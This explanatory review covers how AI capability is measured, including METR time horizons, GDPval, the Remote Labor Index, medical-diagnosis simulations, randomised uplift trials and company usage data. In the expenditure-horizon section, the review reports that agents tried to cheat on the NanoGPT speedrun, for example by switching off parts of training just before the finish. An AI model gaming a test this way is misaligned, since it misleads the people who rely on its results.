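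*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports, for example, that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the set's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours, so that limit depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

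The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, double that for GPT-5.2, released two months before. This seemed to show progress speeding up sharply, but the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include GPT-5.2's estimate of 6 hours. Lee concludes that the newer model was better but that nobody could say by how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated weeks after its release. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

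Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost nearly $1 million. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

### The November 2026 report

METR responded with a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. METR found that some abilities are still improving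 exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The earlier graph showed horizons doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

Results on the new tasks aren't directly comparable with the old trend. When METR revised its tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model was the same. In March, a METR researcher guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like those in the older set. The researcher also thought colleagues might struggle to create new tasks of that kind hard enough to test the guess.

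Newsroom America describes two of the tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can be competent without METR wanting to run it. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

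These findings limit what can be concluded from a time horizon, because progress on work that a program can check may not carry over to work such as choosing a research question. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports much lower success on its researchers' own tasks, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on real work lags far behind METR's trend.

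### The people behind the times

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks given to a model. Most benchmarks use it as a point of comparison, but METR's method uses the time people take as the scale for measuring models, so errors in those times affect every model's result.

The people METR hires are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. About four people typically attempt each task, and some fail. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on other figures, mainly experts' estimates. Usable times are much scarcer for tasks that take eight hours or more, which matter most for assessing frontier models. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks.

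METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task. A programmer who has spent years on a project knows where things are and why colleagues built them that way, while a contractor has to find out. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers and thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in an ordinary job. If a task takes a contractor two hours but a company's own engineer 30 minutes, a model that completes it saves the company 30 minutes of work.

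Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task is hard, but the attempt isn't counted in the average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that counting failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to over four and a half hours.

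The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is because if every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the number of months between doublings stays the same.

That protection fails if the error changes with task length. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks it lists at 16 hours really take eight. A model family that goes from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks in a year seems to have doubled its horizon four times, once every three months, when it has really doubled three times, once every four months. Estimated times for long tasks could easily contain such an error. The listed times for long tasks could also be too short, which would hide some of the progress. ErnestScribbler suspects this may have happened because METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has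 asked METR for the data to check.

### Witkin's critique

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His three main complaints about the original tasks reinforce one another.

The tasks are unrealistic. A program must be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgement. They involve no other agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and their surroundings hardly change unless the model changes them. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for what they called messiness, using 16 such features. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating that as the main result.

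Models may also have seen the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the task families in METR's set to HCAST's ratings of contamination risk and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public questions. Memorised answers would inflate success on only some tasks, distorting the curve as well as raising it.

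His most serious complaint is about the human completion times. METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the HCAST tasks in the original set, it had 286 successful attempts, about three per task, and many came from the same people. METR paid participants by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. If the times are wrong, a rising line on the graph could reflect faults in the scale that better statistics would not fix.

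METR concedes much of the first complaint. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that agents do worse on messier ones, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a scoring program. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job. In a January 2026 reply to misreadings of the graph, listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa sets out the graph's limits and what he considers the core finding. The 30% figure comes from models available in early 2025, so it is stronger evidence that the horizon overstated usefulness at that time than evidence that progress on messy tasks had stalled.

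METR defends the broader trend by pointing to similar exponential growth it found in other fields, though with very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The time a task takes people is strongly related to models' success on software overall, but it doesn't always work as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own test of video understanding, where the relationship was weak, and another team that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant work.

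Witkin's own account of the bonuses weakens the complaint that hourly pay rewarded slow work. Anyone who finished a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time, and the fastest person received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, finishing earned an extra $150 and being fastest earned another $300. Deliberately taking an extra hour would bring in $75 but put the $300 at risk, so it would make financial sense only for someone who had no hope of being fastest.

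Three people give only a rough time for one task, but errors that differ from task to task partly cancel over 200 tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by only 14%. Recruiting from one network is a bigger problem because a bias shared by all the workers won't cancel. Unusually fast workers, for example, would make every horizon too short.

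Witkin is therefore right that nobody should read "two hours" as two hours of an employee's ordinary work. His claim that the graph shows nothing of substance is much less persuasive. Models' horizons have grown from seconds to many hours since 2019, and errors of a factor of two or three can't produce a change that large. The new tasks of November 2026 make leaked answers a less likely explanation for recent gains. But they are much longer than the old tasks, which makes the human times harder to check, so the complaint about human baselines has become stronger for the longest tasks.

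### Measuring by cost instead

A time horizon does not account for the cost of running the model, and it counts each task as either a success or a failure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure, the expenditure horizon, which METR proposed in July 2026. It compares how much people and an AI agent must spend to make the same improvement. Agents often make the first, easy gains more cheaply than people, but they fall behind as the budget grows. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equally good value, so the agent is the better buy only below it.

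METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

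The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 a run on computing and their own operating costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work.

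The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, though he considered most of them minor adjustments. He called one of GPT-5.5's optimisations the "coolest". The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

METR stresses that the human side of the comparison is very uncertain. It estimates that the total human effort on the contest cost about $250,000. But a 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, which at $2,500 each would have cost nearly $900,000. Either the early gains were far cheaper than recent ones, which is plausible, or one of the estimates is badly off. If a 1% gain cost half as much, people would become better value than the agents at smaller budgets, and the agents' horizons would shrink.

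The results are also already dated, because METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which were out by the end of July. The agents worked alone, whereas researchers normally use them as tools. In theory, a person who knows when to hand work to an agent should get more for the money than either could alone, but METR warns against assuming this because its earlier trial with software developers found that AI could slow experienced people down.

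## Tests of real work and trials with people

A time horizon measures the length of a task, but an employer or client mainly wants to know whether the finished work is good enough to use. To get closer to that question, researchers can give AI systems the kind of work people are paid to do and have experts judge the results. They can also run trials in which some people have an AI system and others don't, and measure how much better or worse the first group does.

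### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of office work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and within them the 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and other experts reviewed each one before it was included.

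For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled products from people and models. They could sometimes still tell who had made a product, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which experts judged its product at least as good as the professional's. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so the verdicts depend a good deal on taste.

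When the test launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. OpenAI wrote the test, so a competitor's model coming first is mild evidence that it is fair. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for that model.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model that equals a professional scores above 50%. If 14% of comparisons between two equally good professionals were ties, each would win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that level. GPT-5.5 would also be above parity unless the experts called a tie about 70% of the time.

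With scores this high, GDPval has little room left to show progress. OpenAI left it out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which include newer tests of professional work such as AutomationBench, where Astra scored 41.4%. Artificial Analysis still uses the published GDPval tasks, but compares models' work with that of other models. It rates them using Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, 9 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full. That lead amounts to winning 51% of the time, and is smaller than the margin of error of about 25 points on each rating. The comparisons include no human work, so the ratings don't show how any model compares with a professional.

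### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that freelancers had mostly already done for clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, built it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 358 freelancers from the Upwork website offered samples of their past work, at an average price of $41 each. The researchers added projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 240. The work includes product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

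The AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project without further help. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if a majority think that the agent's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects cost. Across the agents, judges found poor quality in 46% of products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

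Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of how well they recognise good work, because when almost everything fails, judges agree mainly on failures. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of products would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every product that the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard.

The highest score has since risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026) reported the July 2026 update in *Import AI 464*. That report and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give a slightly higher figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.

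Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* publishes scores without error margins, but the margins can be estimated. Fable 5 completed 38 of 240 projects, which gives a margin of about 4.6 percentage points either way. Its 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 is larger than the 5.8-point margin on the difference between them. Opus 4.8 completed only five more projects than GPT-5.5, which could be due to chance.

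Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Better conditions alone don't seem to explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements. But the published table shows no older model retested under the July conditions, so it's unclear how much of the rise they explain.

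The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge in place of people. It set the judge's pass mark so that the judge passed about as many of the older models' products as people had. The judge then passed far too much of the newer models' work, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to see this, and AI agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help track which are improving.

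### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval but completed 6% of projects on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Readers could conclude from the first figure alone that AI can already do most office work, or from the second alone that it can do almost none.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them from experience | Mostly past freelance projects |
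| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest score for GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The main cause is probably the type of product. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which models do well. Most RLI projects have to look or sound right, and models are much weaker at checking whether they do. The agents also work on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop and some other standard design programs, so they have to use substitutes.

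The length of the projects is a less convincing explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI does not fall as human working time rises, so it decided against calculating time horizons from it. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long ones in minutes. Scores were also low on a third test, APEX-Agents, whose banking, consulting and law tasks take people only about two hours. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. Its makers deliberately made the tasks hard for models and filled the work folders with irrelevant files.

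Neither percentage measures the share of paid work that AI can do. Both tests exclude physical work and projects that require talking with the client. They also give the model a complete brief, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request left out some of the context. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to make AI more useful as an assistant, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems a fair reading of GDPval's high scores, but the RLI's low scores are a reason not to expect equally high scores on other kinds of work.

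### Diagnosing simulated patients

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, has a more objective standard because each case has a known diagnosis. The company's system, MAI-DxO, starts with a patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis, which is closer to a doctor's work than taking a multiple-choice exam.

Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for general physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On a set of 325 emergency cases that were more ordinary, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests the system ordered were also estimated to cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians ordered.

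MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that discuss the case, but most of its accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the hard cases. Coordination added about four points and saved roughly $3,000 in tests per case. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its score from 46% to nearly 69%.

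The physicians' score depends heavily on the rules. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that in the 2025 version of the study, they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and diagnosed 19.9% of the hard cases. In the 2026 version they could consult reference materials but still worked alone. Hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, so the comparison doesn't show that the system is better than the people who would treat these patients.

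The simulation also replaces the patient with another AI agent, which looks up the answers to MAI-DxO's questions in the case file, as *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer, and a doctor may notice something that nobody wrote down. The cases are also a narrow selection. Journals publish unusual cases with a clear answer, and the emergency cases all ended in admission to hospital. A system that was too quick to suspect serious illness might do well on both sets and then send many healthy people for needless tests.

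Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal treatment. This will address the lack of real patients, but comparing the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions won't show how doctors perform when they use the system. They might accept its good advice or overrule it.

### Uplift and random assignment

Uplift is the change in people's performance caused by giving them an AI system, and it can be negative. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't measures uplift poorly, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, programmers who choose to use AI may be more skilled than their colleagues, or may use it mainly for easy jobs.

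In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. A difference in results too large to be luck must then come from the AI. Researchers can instead randomise the tasks, so that each person does some with AI and some without. This removes differences between people from the comparison and lets a small group provide a lot of data.

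METR ran a randomized trial with software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large, well-established public projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, most of which would take an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

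The jobs took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but poor evidence of how much. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The gap between the effect people believed AI had on their work and the measured effect is arguably the more important result. The 19% figure applies to a small group of experts using early 2025 tools on code they knew very well, where an assistant has least to add. But if people can be wrong about even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, surveys that ask workers how much time it saves them are weak evidence in any setting.

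### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) complains about posts that present the first estimate as proof of an 18% productivity boost, even though METR considers the data unreliable.

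But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which led to more refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

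Random assignment can't fix this, because it only balances the tasks that people submit. Suppose that every task takes a developer equally long without AI, and that AI cuts that time by 10% on half of the tasks and by 60% on the other half. The saving across all tasks is 35%, but if the developer submits only the first kind, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Other problems arose after tasks were assigned. Some developers abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. Some also told METR that the quality of their work, such as the amount of testing or documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI, which comparing completion times doesn't measure.

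METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and that AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. In a later summary, it calls the acceleration material. This is plausible, but it depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial showed how wrong they can be. A reanalysis of the data by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support. It found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had predicted large savings, though 12% is far less than a cut from 20 hours to two. The developers' predictions therefore seem to have contained some information, and the tasks they held back may well have shown larger gains.

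METR is considering several other designs. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI would stop them from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay should improve compliance but would cost more. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent selection, but it would lose the main strength of the original trial, which was that developers did their own work.

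### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical biology tasks in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet. The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed the core set of tasks.

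Only four of the 77 people in the group with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the group without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, and the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate or nearly eliminating it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

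The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, so "no significant difference" would mislead readers who took it to mean that AI made no difference. It also can't show what someone with more training would have achieved with the same models.

### Tutors that help and tutors that don't

Three 2026 randomised trials of AI tutors show how much a tutor's effect depends on who uses it and where. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of classmates.

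*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks with a Gemini tutor produced a gain in mathematics larger than what students there typically learn in a year. Teachers led the sessions, and the strongest students gained most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile.

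The two trials don't show that the Gemini tutor is better than the American one, because they differ in the students' ages, the subjects, the teachers' role and the outcome, which was a mathematics score in one and a course grade in the other. The same tutor may help students who might otherwise get little individual attention but tempt busy undergraduates to skip the reading. Neither trial tested that explanation or could separate the model's contribution from other factors.

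Sometimes people barely use the system. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports small gains from Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, about the same as from the lessons without one. Students seldom opened the tutor, so the trial measured the effect of offering it. That result is useful to a school deciding whether to buy the tutor, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the model can teach.

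### What a trial says about the model

A trial's result depends on the model, its software, the people using it, their training and what the comparison group had instead. A clearly positive result shows that the model can help at least those people with that job. If the result is zero or negative, the model may lack the ability, or people may have asked it the wrong questions, ignored good answers or trusted bad ones. A trial that finds no uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, for much the same reason that a low benchmark score is.

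Researchers could learn about the model itself by giving different models to different groups and keeping everything else the same. Such trials would have to be large, because the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it. Detecting an effect half as big takes about four times as many participants. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies use randomised trials to track how far AI is automating their research, but warns that the trials require significantly more effort than surveys or automated tests.

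Much of that effort is time, because researchers have to recruit and train people, wait while they work and then analyse the results. They often keep the same model throughout so that everyone receives the same treatment. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, by which time AI developers had released several stronger models. METR let the software developers in its second experiment use the latest tools, which kept the trial more current, but its estimate therefore averages over whatever tools people used during those months.

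Estimates based on companies' own output are faster to produce than trials. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July 2026 that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His estimate is much more up to date than any trial, but without a comparison group it can't show how much those researchers would have produced without AI.

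## Usage records and documented achievements

Trials take months, but AI companies gather evidence about real work every day because they store users' requests and the models' responses. These records, called deployment data, show how people use AI systems outside tests and how well the systems do. Reviewers also draw on documented achievements, such as a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Usage records yield a success rate for ordinary work, although it is often unclear whether a particular task succeeded. A checked proof is certainly a success, but outsiders can't work out a success rate from it because they rarely learn how many attempts failed.

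### How a conversation becomes a statistic

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies' analysts draw a sample and have a model read it. The model sorts the conversations by type of task, estimates how long each task would have taken a person without AI, and marks the task as a success or a failure.

The best-known public example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Research* explains that Claude answers the same questions about every sampled conversation to provide five measures: the task's complexity, its purpose, the skill involved, how much autonomy Claude had, and whether it succeeded.

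The latest edition, from June 2026, samples use densely enough to track it hour by hour, and separates people's own conversations from traffic through the API, the interface that connects other software to Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A new classifier labels what each conversation produced. Almost 93% produced something tangible, such as an explanation, a document or a script, according to Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*. This figure doesn't measure success, because it also counts wrong explanations and scripts that crash.

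A sample can mislead even if every label is correct. Claude's users don't represent workers as a whole, and their requests change with the time of day and the season. For the previous edition, Anthropic (2026) used a single week in February, during which it also released Claude Opus 4.6, so the results probably mix old and new models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that between November and February, personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai use and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while programming increasingly moved to the API. Such shifts could raise or lower the average success rate even if the model stayed the same.

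The results of sorting the sample depend on what counts as one task. If a user hands over a week-long project in thirty pieces, checking each before going on, the classifier could count thirty short tasks or one very long one. The choice matters because people do split their work. *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that long tasks succeeded more often when users broke them into smaller steps and corrected the results.

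The estimate of human time is probably the weakest part of the method. METR times paid participants on most of its tasks, but here a model estimates the time from a transcript. The result depends on whether the estimate is for an expert who knows the project or for a newcomer. Random errors also distort the results, even if overestimates and underestimates balance out. Some quick tasks are placed in the four-hour group, making long tasks look easier than they are, and some long tasks are placed in the ten-minute group, making short tasks look harder. The success rate then appears to fall more slowly with task length than it really does, so the estimated length at which it drops below 80% tends to be too short.

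A task's success often depends on events that the transcript doesn't cover. Code may fail a week later, and a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Users may also not notice a failure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

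A classifier's mistakes can also make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of successes but also counts 20% of failures as successes. If the true success rate doubles from 23% to 46%, the measured rate rises only from 36% to 52%.

Even an accurate success rate depends on the user as well as the model. The Decoder reports that experienced users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers on the same kind of task, after Anthropic controlled for model, purpose and country. Anthropic had earlier found that Claude's replies tend to match the education level of the user's request.

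The January 2026 edition, the first to measure success, found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks estimated to take a person longer, a pattern also seen in benchmarks. The Decoder reports that the sample was a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API transcripts. The agreement with METR's results is encouraging but not fully independent of the method, because Claude both estimated the times and judged whether the tasks succeeded. If a conversation went badly, Claude may have judged the task both longer and less successful than a person would.

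### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI has applied a similar method to its own researchers, who use AI agents to build better AI. In September 2026, it described using an agent to classify the researchers' sessions with coding agents. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several bands of estimated human time, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band still needed at least one human intervention.

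The September rates cover only tasks for which the classifier could establish the outcome. Excluding the other tasks sensibly limits guesswork, but it could bias the rates in either direction. Failures may be easier to confirm than successes when a program visibly crashes, or harder when a researcher abandons the work without saying so.

OpenAI updated the figures on 18 November, this time reporting the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. It estimates that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

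Results varied widely with the kind of work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two rates to add to the three that OpenAI highlights:

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
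| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If agents always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks in the last row of the table, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 60% of the two combined would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI limits this effect by reporting its rates within bands of human time, but each band still mixes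 many kinds of work.

The bias could also go the other way, because researchers who trust a better model may give it harder and vaguer assignments, which would hide some of its improvement. OpenAI's September data show researchers delegating more complex work over time. The published figures don't show which effect was larger, so the doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to these researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

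The two reports also show how heavily researchers rely on agents. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day by mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure input, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

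OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its computing power in another. In another small survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Such strong preferences deserve some weight, but METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up.

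### Google's figures and the thirtyfold gap

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it published a chart of agents' success on its own staff's tasks, covering only one period. Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but says that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

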